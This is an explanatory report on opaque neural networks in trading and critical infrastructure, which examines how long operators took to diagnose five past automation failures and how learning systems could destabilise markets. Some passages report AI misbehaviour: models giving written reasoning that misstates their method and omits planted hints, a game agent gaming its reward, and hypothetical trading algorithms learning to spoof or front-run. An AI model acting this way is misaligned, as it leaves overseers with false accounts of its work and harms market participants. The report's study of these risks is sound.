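# Opaque neural networks in trading and critical infrastructure: failures operators cannot diagnose, and how to guard against them

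## What it means to connect a neural network to a market or a public service

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data rather than on rules a person wrote. Trading firms, grid companies, water suppliers and transport operators connect these programs to systems that many people rely on. The network may only advise a person, or it may act by itself, sending an order to an exchange or a command to a valve. People can see its inputs and outputs, but they usually can't tell from its internal workings why it produced one output and not another. This is called opacity. It matters most when something goes wrong, because the operator (the person or team who runs the system and steps in when it malfunctions) then has to choose a remedy without knowing what the fault is.

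### From inputs to an output

An older trading program might follow the rule "sell if the price has fallen two per cent since purchase". Anyone who reads the rule can tell why a sale happened and which price will trigger the next one. The same is true of a waterworks rule that opens the relief valve when the water in the tank passes four metres. Long programs of this sort contain bugs and can be hard to follow, but a person wrote each line, and each line has a meaning.

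A network has layers of simple units in place of lines. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum to the next layer, commonly after turning a negative sum into zero. The last layer gives the output. A toy network with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Let *s* be the surplus of sell orders over buy orders, and *p* the fall in price over the last minute, in per cent:

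A = max(0, 2*s* + *p* − 0.4)
B = max(0, 4*p* − *s*)
score = 1.5A − 2B

The program sells when the score is above 0.5. With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2, A is 0.8, B is 0.3 and the score is 0.6, so it sells. If the price had fallen further, to *p* = 0.3, the score would have been −0.05 and the program would not have sold. But with *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.2, B is zero, and a slightly larger fall raises the score. Whether a falling price makes this network sell therefore depends on the other input, and can't be determined from any single weight. With six weights and one constant, a patient reader can still work through every case. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights, according to *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee.

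Nobody chooses the weights of a real network directly. Training starts from arbitrary numbers, compares the network's outputs with the wanted ones, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The result can surprise the developers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. It learned to do this with a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Labelling a network's units one by one explains little, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

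A network's good record does not show that its computation is sound. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical outputs even though one computes them soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut that fails when conditions change. Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs to suggest which of them mattered, but it does not show how the network combined them. In the toy network, it could show that the price fall counted against selling without revealing that the same fall would count in favour if there were more sellers. Research on the computation itself is advancing, but *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey from late 2025, still described it as confined to toy models or small fragments of larger ones, with little use outside research.

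People are opaque too, as Hall acknowledges. Colleagues can predict a trader because they know how she reacts, without examining her brain. An operator could in principle rely on a network in the same way, without understanding its internal workings. But networks react less smoothly than people do, in ways described below. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) add, in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, that a person's unexplained choice still reflects motives and experience, whereas a network's opacity comes directly from its complexity.

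According to *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, the bank phased out a deep neural network that placed its currency orders, citing the model's complexity and trouble interpreting the data. It turned to simpler models that it could explain to clients. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, said in 2023 that it expects firms to be able to explain why they sent an order. In a later study, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM acknowledged that this once simple question is "no longer straightforward" to answer for complex models.

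### Predictors, trial-and-error learners and agents

In supervised prediction, the training data contain the right answers and the network learns to reproduce them. Price forecasting is the standard example in markets. The AFM found in 2023 that several firms used machine learning on a large scale to predict prices from the state of the order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. Hall noted that most of those models were simple regressions, not neural networks. By 2026 the AFM was describing market makers that used self-learning models to forecast short-term price movements. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a practitioners' review from an industry standards body, found that AI most often supplies an input, such as a price forecast, to a larger system whose trading logic contains no AI.

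A reinforcement learning system learns without being given correct answers. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Brokers can use it to split a large order into small ones to avoid moving the price, with the model speeding up or slowing down trading as conditions change. The AFM encountered no reinforcement learning in 2023, but three years later it devoted much of its chapter on execution to the risks of such algorithms.

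A language-model agent is a text-generating network connected to tools. The model reads a request, writes an action such as a search or a command, receives the result as text and continues. Coding agents, which write a program, run it and correct it, are a familiar example. Language models have a smaller role in trading so far. As of February 2026, FMSB understood that generative AI had no direct use in trading. It gives the example of a language model that turns news and central-bank publications into a signal for other models.

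An agent can also write down its reasoning, but this is an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table for sums of about that size with a separate addition calculation. When asked for its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. In other tests, researchers planted an answer in the question, and the models that adopted it often failed to mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem, and these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, operators take a risk if they treat the written reasoning as a record of what the model did.

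### When the output changes the next input

Connecting a neural network to a valve or an exchange creates a feedback loop, in which the network's output affects its next input. A gauge reports the water level, the network computes a valve setting, and the valve moves, which changes the level the gauge reports next. Hall describes a market in the same terms, as a machine whose output changes the world from which it takes its next input. By contrast, a network that sorts photographs doesn't change them. Its makers can measure its error rate on labelled pictures they have set aside and expect a similar rate on future pictures, provided those resemble the test set.

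FMSB describes a hypothetical reinforcement-learning agent that treats short-term price movements as signals, including those caused by its own trades. When it sells, the price drops. By its own criteria, the agent is then right to sell faster, which lowers the price again.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the study of such loops, which is called performative prediction. The paper's simplest example is a navigation app that fills an empty side road by recommending it to everybody leaving a concert. Ordinary training minimises a model's error on old data. Once the model is connected, the error that matters is that of its weights, θ, on D(θ), the data that the world produces under the model's influence.

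Retraining on the new data fixes the problem only under certain conditions. If the app forecasts a journey of θ minutes on the side road, the real journey might take 60 − 0.5θ minutes, because a shorter forecast attracts more cars. A forecast of 30 then leads to a journey of 45. When the app is retrained to forecast 45, the journey takes 37.5 minutes, and further rounds give 41.25 and so on towards 40, where forecast and journey agree. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the journey takes 100 − 1.5θ minutes, forecast and journey would still agree at 40, but a first forecast of 30 leads to journeys of 55, then 17.5, then 73.75, and every round of retraining makes the error worse. The two cases differ only in how drivers respond to the forecast, which no test on stored data would have shown.

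A stable model is not necessarily the best one available. An engineer can confirm that a model is stable by checking it against the data it produces, but to confirm that it is the best, she would have to know what data every alternative would have produced, and only one model was running. Forecasts are also hard to evaluate when the operator uses them to change the outcome. Some American school districts, for example, predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then help them. If one of those pupils graduates, the help may have worked even though the forecast looks wrong. Similarly, if engineers prevent an overload that was forecast on a grid, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

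### Tight coupling and systemic risk

The harm a bad output does depends on what the network is connected to. The usual terms for describing this come from *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow classified systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the staff cannot easily observe. In a tightly coupled system, the links between parts are so fast or rigid that a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can intervene. A post office is loosely coupled because letters can be held while somebody looks for a mistake, which is not possible with electricity. Perrow argued that in a system both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that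 nobody predicted, however careful the staff. He called these accidents normal because the system's structure makes them inevitable, and he held that added safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. If a system could not be redesigned, he thought society might do better to give up the technology.

Researchers at Berkeley responded by pointing to organisations that had avoided catastrophe in such conditions, including air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. These cases weaken the claim that accidents are inevitable. They are less reassuring about neural networks, because a carrier deck's safety arguably depends largely on the crew's thorough knowledge of its equipment, and operators cannot know an opaque network as well. A neural network also has, within a single component, the kind of hidden interactions that Perrow described between components.

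Systemic risk is the risk that a fault in one firm or component spreads until the whole market or service stops working properly. For finance, Cecchetti and colleagues trace it to five sources:

- institutions that owe money on demand but hold assets they cannot sell quickly
- many institutions exposed to the same danger
- chains of obligations between them
- services with too few alternative suppliers
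- borrowing, which magnifies losses

They also argue that the danger can cross from one sector to another, though they describe a possibility and not a recorded event. A failed AI system in a power grid could halt payments and trading, and so cause a financial crisis. FMSB considers the present systemic risk from AI in trading limited, because human supervision and independent controls stand between the models and the market. AFM is more worried about models that interact in a "tightly coupled system", where the combined result may be harmful even if each firm behaves sensibly. The two positions are compatible as long as the controls act faster than problems spread between the models.

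### Four ways to fail with nothing broken

A network can produce a harmful output while every sensor, cable and line of code works as designed. The most common reason to expect this is distribution shift, which occurs when the network meets conditions that differ from those of its training. For example, a network that learned to forecast electricity demand from years when few homes had solar panels would overestimate demand on the grid on a bright afternoon in a town where most homes now have them. When the difference builds up slowly, it is called drift. AFM warns that a trading model's behaviour can drift because of changes in its data, even while its code stays the same.

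A very small change in its input can make a network fail. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a picture of a panda that a network had classified correctly and altered the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then classified it as a gibbon. Hall asks whether a tiny movement in prices, accidental or deliberate, might likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A person can see that the altered picture still shows a panda, but nobody can tell by looking at a pattern of prices whether the new signal is a mistake or a real discovery.

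A third kind of failure occurs when people specify the goal incorrectly. In a well-known experiment retold by the AFM, a reinforcement-learning system was meant to win a boat race in a computer game, but its reward included bonus points. Instead of finishing the race, it circled to collect the same bonuses over and over. The training worked, but the reward misstated the aim. The AFM compares this to spoofing, which means placing orders only to move the price. An algorithm rewarded for executing trades cheaply could learn to spoof by trial and error, without any information that it is illegal. Both the AFM and FMSB describe this as a possibility.

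A neural network can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Many classifiers convert their final scores into percentages that add up to 100. If a road camera is trained only on cars, lorries and bicycles, it must divide that 100% among those three labels even when a horse walks past, and it may well give 97% to "bicycle". The percentage compares the available labels without measuring whether any of them is correct. The network that labelled the altered panda a gibbon gave that label a higher confidence score than it would give practically any photograph of a real gibbon, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would have missed the error.

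### What makes a failure undiagnosable

Operators can diagnose some failures even when the network is opaque. If a frozen gauge sent the same reading all night and the network kept the valve shut, an engineer can find the faulty gauge without examining the network's internals. A diagnosis also doesn't have to explain every weight. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard, under which people understand a network if they know enough to predict its behaviour or achieve some other purpose. By that standard, an operator has found the cause of a failure when she knows what conditions would make it recur and what change would prevent it.

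A failure is undiagnosable when operators do not find its cause in time to act, or do not find it at all. Whether they can act in time depends on the time budget, which is the interval between the first sign of a fault and serious harm. It must be longer than the time a person needs to notice, understand and respond. A trading fault that does its damage in four minutes is undiagnosable in this sense, even if analysts explain it days later. The same fault might have been an ordinary repair at a reservoir that takes two days to empty.

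Operators may never find the cause of a failure, even when they have plenty of time. The records may be missing, or the network may have kept learning, so that the weights that produced the bad output no longer exist. Several explanations may also fit the evidence equally well. A plausible wrong explanation is worse than none, because investigators stop looking. Barez and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on written reasoning with a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the shape as a fixed sign, while the car's written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead. The engineers look for the reason the car failed to detect the cyclist, so they repair the wrong fault and leave in place the misclassification that will cause the next collision.

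## What earlier automation failures took to explain

The five failures described here happened in ordinary software and electrical controls, not neural networks, and official investigators examined each one at length. They give a baseline for how long diagnosis takes when engineers can, in principle, read every rule the system follows. An operator who deploys a neural network has little reason to expect a quicker diagnosis.

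### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

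Knight's order router split each customer order, called the parent, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if it ran, even once the parent was complete.

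In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked. When trading opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

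The first sign had come at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff could see an enormous position building up, but it was in an account that combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

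Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because they suspected the latest change. Power Peg then started on those servers too. The SEC published its findings 14½ months later, but that interval includes an enforcement case. Knight's own engineers must have understood the fault much sooner, though the SEC doesn't say when.

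### One flight plan, two identical computers

NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, uses a program to extract the British part of each flight plan for its controllers. On 28 August 2023 that program and its backup both stopped within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, commissioned an independent panel, whose *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs the day almost minute by minute.

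At 08:32 the program received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system had already added waypoints, which are named positions along the route. The program found where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. That code was in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. A built-in check treated this as impossible, and the program disconnected itself to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself.

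The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware faults, and NATS cited the cost of developing and checking a second, different program. The software had processed more than 15 million plans before this combination occurred.

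Controllers could keep working at first because their own system held four hours of flight data. But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the program typically processed 800 an hour at busy times. Flight restrictions began at 11:00, and the stored data ran out at 12:32. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

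The program would not stay running, and an engineer on duty rebooted it at 08:59. A more specialised colleague, on call at home because it was a public holiday, tried to fix it remotely, then travelled in, arrived at 11:47 and led full hardware restarts until 12:28. The restarts could not work because a separate message switch kept the troublesome plan at the front of its queue until it received confirmation of processing, and sent the plan again each time the connection returned. Both systems were behaving as designed. Gatwick Airport recorded that NATS told it at 11:40 that the fault had been identified, but engineers did not isolate the message until 12:58, 4 hours and 26 minutes into the incident, under the supplier's direction.

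Much of that time passed before NATS contacted the right people. It followed its escalation rules and waited more than three hours to contact its own design expert, and more than four to contact the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft. NATS's engineers knew the program and the message switch individually, but the supplier better understood how the two worked together. Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. An earlier call might have led to a diagnosis in the time available, although the supplier also said that the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several possible causes.

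Nine days after the failure, ADS Advance's *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (2023) reported that NATS's preliminary report had already set out the causes. According to the CAA, the panel's final report appeared on 14 November 2024. It added that NATS had discovered, in tests in June 2024, that the 2018 version of the software contained a separate check that would have sent the plan to a person and continued processing the others. The supplier omitted it when rewriting the software in 2021, and NATS had not known that the check existed.

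### The alarms that fell silent in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days.

The task force dated the first computer failures at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, to 14:14. The software that gave operators visual and audible signals of events on their system was among what failed, IT World Canada reported from the interim findings. Without working alarms, a control room can look much as it does when nothing is wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of the company's main transmission lines failed while staff were handling many telephone calls. Each lost line pushed more power onto those that remained. Lower-voltage lines in northern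 Ohio began to fail at 15:39, another main line disconnected just before 16:06, and by 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. Operators had almost two hours after the first computer failure, but the collapse spread beyond the region in the last few minutes.

Engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug in the alarm software. According to The Register (2004), they reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory belonging to the supplier, GE Energy, by feeding in alarms and slowing the program with deliberate delays. Two processes had written to the same data at the same time and corrupted it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, so the program could run correctly for a long time before failing.

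Finding the bug did not settle what had caused the blackout. The task force published its *Interim Report* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2003) in November, about three months after the blackout, and its final report the following April. In July 2004 NERC, the industry's reliability body, argued in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes lay in the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. One of the lines had touched a tree, and NERC wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose" when somebody was responsible for trimming it. The same reasoning applies to the alarm bug.

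### Two collapses with no single cause

On 6 May 2010, the day of the American flash crash, bad news about European government debt had already pushed prices down. At 14:32 an institutional firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. By 14:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions very briefly, were passing contracts rapidly among themselves. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 14:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then recovered. Fortune (2020) put the loss in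 share values at around $1 trillion, most of which the market regained.

Market participants saw prices collapse, in some cases to one cent a share, without any news to explain it. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third because it repeatedly took more than a second to respond. That evening the SEC (2010) could announce only that it and the futures regulator, the CFTC, were reviewing "unusual trading activity".

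*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) set out six lines of inquiry but no settled cause twelve days after the events. Staff at the two agencies had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not rule them out. They had to combine hundreds of millions of data points from trading venues that kept their records in different ways. They had also noticed one account that only sold E-mini futures from 14:32 to 14:51 and made up about nine per cent of the volume. But the same trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, so the staff still had to explain why the market had failed to absorb this one.

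They also could not yet tell whether a safeguard had helped. The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in a share when its price moves sharply. Some people thought the slowdown had steadied prices on 6 May, and others thought it had diverted orders to venues with even fewer buyers.

The final findings on the crash of 6 May 2010 came out on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The next day, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, but economists were still reanalysing the order records more than five years after the crash.

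Spain and Portugal lost power even faster on 28 April 2025. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the first generators disconnected in Spain at 12:32, and within about 90 seconds the cascade had cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Operators could see that generators were disconnecting, but 90 seconds was too short to work out why.

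After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel. The panel published a detailed sequence of events on 3 October, more than five months later (ENTSO-E, *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). Power Peak Digest noted that a definitive root cause would have to wait for the final report, which followed on 20 March 2026. That report attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations (rhythmic swings in the power system), gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected or rapidly cut their output (ENTSO-E, 2026). Generators disconnect to prevent damage when the voltage is too high. If some of those that disconnect had been holding the voltage down, it rises further and more generators disconnect, and this can happen even when each one responds correctly to its own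 measurements.

### Harm time against diagnosis time

The table measures harm starting from the first sign staff could have noticed, except for Knight, where the 45 minutes start with the first bad trade.

| Failure | Time to harm | Time to a working diagnosis | Time to a published cause | Evidence that settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | About 13 minutes | None during the crash; hypotheses after 12 days | Nearly 5 months | Order and trade records combined across markets |
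| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes, after 89 minutes of unread warnings | No time published | 14½ months | Old code on one server, the history of changes to it, and the warning e-mails |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Just under 2 hours | About 8 weeks for the alarm bug | 3 months (interim), 7½ months (final) | Sequence of line failures; alarm crash reproduced in a laboratory |
| UK air traffic control, 2023 | 2 hours 28 minutes to flight restrictions | 4 hours 26 minutes | 9 days (company), 14½ months (independent panel) | The isolated flight plan; later tests of an older software version |
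| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About 90 seconds | None before power was lost | Nearly 11 months | Grid data assembled and analysed by an expert panel |

The British case allows the fairest comparison because the panel recorded both times to the minute. Diagnosis took nearly twice as long as the time available. Publication dates measure difficulty less well, since they also depend on legal settlements, the breadth of an inquiry and the time taken to agree a text. Operators cannot use these cases to estimate how long diagnosis usually takes, because a failure that engineers explain in ten minutes rarely leads to an official inquiry. The cases do show that a system made of readable parts can do its damage well before anyone works out what went wrong.

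Operators often need to know much less than investigators do. FirstEnergy's staff needed to know that their alarms had stopped that afternoon, so that they could check the lines by other means, but they didn't need to find the race condition behind the failure. Knight could have ended its losses by disconnecting the router without knowing what was wrong with it, and the SEC criticised the firm for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

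### Whether opacity or complexity is the main obstacle

The precision of some of these explanations is one argument for the view that networks would make such failures worse. Investigators of the Knight failure identified the moved counting step, the reused flag and the server that the technician missed. NATS listed the four conditions under which a flight plan would trigger the fault in its system, and engineers installed a filter against them. In both cases people knew what would make the failure recur and what change would prevent it.

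Suppose instead that NATS had used a neural network trained on past flight plans, and it had confused Deauville with Devil's Lake. Engineers could have found the plan that failed and added it to the training data. But with no written rule to inspect, nobody could have listed the other routes that would cause the same confusion. Comparing versions would also have been less useful. NATS learned about the lost safeguard because an older build contained a recognisable check that the newer one lacked, but two trained versions of a network may differ in nearly every weight without any one difference corresponding to a missing rule.

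The old-fashioned program also failed visibly, because a programmer had written a check that stopped it when a route was impossible. A neural network would normally produce some output for the same plan. Unless engineers had added a similar check, controllers might have received a wrong route without any alarm.

The opposing view is that readable code helped little while the harm was happening. Knight's technicians had access to their own code and still made the problem worse. At NATS, two systems each worked as their designers intended, and the missing knowledge was about the link between them. Engineers found even the alarm bug, an ordinary programming error, only when they slowed the software down in a laboratory. A failure can be easier to reproduce in a network with fixed weights, which will normally repeat a decision if investigators have logged the input and can replay it.

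Complexity explains even more in the flash crash and the Iberian blackout. Traders had made sales of similar size without a crash, so nobody could have predicted the crash from the selling program alone. The outcome also depended on how many buyers were left and how other firms responded. Likewise, engineers could have understood every Spanish generator's protective settings and still failed to foresee what would happen when many generators disconnected in quick succession.

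A neural network is harder to investigate than a human trader, although neither can be fully explained. Investigators can question a trader, who may misremember or lie, and compare her answers with her messages and orders. A price-forecasting network produces no explanation of its forecasts, and a language model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of how it reached its answer.

An exact diagnosis can also encourage too narrow a repair. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly went on using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm found the cause and changed the system concerned, but did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. Ten months later its router failed. The British panel saw the same danger, and welcomed the regulator's plan to ensure the flight-planning system could survive errors nobody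 had foreseen. Engineers who cannot find the fault inside a network have to rely on the kind of outside protection that Knight lacked, such as a limit on total orders.

On this evidence, complexity and poor organisation were the main obstacles while these failures were under way. Had the systems been opaque, the opacity would have caused the most trouble afterwards, when engineers had to prevent a repetition. Complexity and opacity also reinforce each other, because people diagnose complex systems largely by elimination. An engineer can rule out an ordinary component by showing that it met its specification. A neural network usually has no specification detailed enough to determine the right output, so she may be unable to rule it out even when the fault lies elsewhere.

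## How learning systems can destabilise trading

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 2012 because its order router ran code it should not have run. Learned trading systems raise another concern because several networks could together drive a market down even if each worked as its owner intended. Economists have studied this mostly with equations and simulated markets, and its practical importance depends on how much control trading firms give to networks.

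### What trading firms use now

In its 2023 survey of trading firms, the AFM mostly found simple regressions, which according to Hall were linear or logistic. The models used the size and balance of the order book, recent price trends and volatility, and did not estimate what an asset was worth.

A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weight on waiting buy orders is positive, each additional order raises the forecast by the same amount. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability, but more buy orders still always raise it. In a neural network, more buy orders can raise or lower the forecast depending on the other inputs, as in the toy example.

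By April 2026 AFM was describing a shift towards adaptive systems that learn in real time and combine signals from many assets. Some models price one asset from its inferred relationship with others. Firms can also feed in news, satellite images and transcripts of company earnings calls. AFM observes that firms now compete more on the quality of their models and less on speed.

A trading system can use learned models at several points. At the currency dealer that FMSB describes, a language model first turns news into signals, and other models then forecast prices and client demand. Reinforcement learning helps pace orders and adjust the prices quoted to clients. A final layer, which uses no AI, checks every trade against limits on size, price and position. Because the language model is slow, the dealer keeps it several steps away from the market.

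FMSB found no trading system running with full autonomy. Its account comes from its own members, who have some interest in showing that existing controls are adequate, but the regulator AFM also reported that autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread. Across financial services, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in October 2026 that 80% of firms answering their full survey used agents to support decisions under human control. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

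*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB), cites a much larger estimate, that trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share volume in the United States and other major markets. This is hard to reconcile with the cautious picture unless "machine learning" includes simple regressions, as it did in the AFM's survey. The estimate does not measure the share of trading that neural networks direct.

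### Val, a network that trades on value

Hall's 2024 speech was a thought experiment about networks that choose trades as well as forecast prices. The first, which he called Val, estimates what an asset is worth from all the data it can read, then buys when the price is below that estimate and sells when it is above it. Its developers would train it on past prices and then refine it with human feedback, repeatedly asking people to choose between two possible behaviours. Hall says a drawback of this method is that nobody knows the resulting reward function.

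Val outperforms human traders through a long calm period, so investors move their money to it and the humans leave. Early in his career, Hall saw this happen to traders who raced to respond to American employment figures, where people no longer expect to beat computers. Prices become more accurate as a result, but the market loses people who might have bought when Val sold. Hall suspects that human limitations are useful here, because people who can't read everything attend to different things and so have more reason to disagree than networks that can.

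Val could fail because flawed training makes it erratic, or because conditions change and it can't adapt. Letting it keep learning might help it adapt, but new learning can completely overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Crowding makes either failure worse, because as more money follows one strategy, the profit on each trade shrinks and firms borrow more to keep up their returns.

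When a fund has borrowed to invest, losses can force it to sell. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of shares, has borrowed £90 million to buy them, and keeps its holdings at ten times its capital. If prices fall by 1%, its shares are worth £99 million and its capital is £9 million. To return to ten times capital, it must sell £9 million of shares. A fund that had borrowed £50 million, and kept its holdings at twice its capital, would need to sell only £1 million.

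Hall cites as a precedent Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that almost collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia. Its risk calculations left out data from the volatile markets of 1987. The fund's history supports his point about crowding and borrowed money, but it did not use neural networks, so its history does not show whether networks would crowd together in the same way.

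### How correlated selling multiplies a shock

A simple formula shows why it matters whether traders respond alike. Suppose each 1% fall in the price triggers sales that push it down by a further *k*%. An initial shock of size *S* then causes a second fall of *kS*, which causes a third of *k*²*S*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the falls add up to

*S* + *kS* + *k*²*S* + … = *S* / (1 − *k*)

The total is 1.25 times the original shock when *k* = 0.2, twice when *k* = 0.5, and ten times when *k* = 0.9.

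Correlated behaviour raises *k* even if no firm trades more than before. Imagine ten firms of equal size. After each 1% fall, a firm that sells pushes the price down by another 0.1%, and a firm that buys pushes it up by the same amount. *k* then depends only on how many firms sell and how many buy.

| Firms selling | Firms buying | Firms waiting | *k* | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
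| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 20% |

Raising *k* has a larger effect when *k* is already high. An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.4 percentage points to the final fall, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 10. Market participants can therefore become much more alike without any obvious change in the market's ordinary movements, and the market can then react violently once *k* is high.

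*k* also rises during a fall when buyers withdraw, because each sale then moves the price further, as happened in the flash crash of 2010. If each firm's sales in the example moved the price by 0.12% instead of 0.1%, nine sellers would give *k* = 1.08. The sum would then have no limit, and the fall would continue until the sellers ran out, new buyers arrived or the exchange stopped trading. The formula ignores time as well. Outside buyers have a chance to respond to sales spread over a week, but may not if the same sales take place within a second.

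Networks could also lower *k*. If their buying after each fall reversed half of it, *k* would be −0.5 and a 2% shock would shrink to about 1.3%. AFM gives a reason to expect something like this: better forecasts reduce a market maker's risk of trading with somebody who knows more, so a market maker that has them may keep quoting prices when a human would have withdrawn. Whether learning systems stabilise a market depends on what they do after a fall, and their average performance on calm days is a poor guide to that.

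### Flo, a network that trades on order flow

Hall's second imaginary network, Flo, predicts what other traders will do and ignores what an asset is worth. If a pension fund has to keep selling for several more hours, Flo sells an underpriced asset because its price will soon fall further. High-frequency firms already trade on such predictions over short periods, by studying the order book or by submitting small orders and watching the response.

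AFM describes how self-learning algorithms could learn to trade ahead of large investors. A large investor who buys steadily leaves a pattern, and an algorithm may find it profitable to buy first and push up the price the investor pays. This needs no inside information. If it happens consistently, large investors may move their trades to less visible venues, which leaves fewer orders on the public market to absorb a shock.

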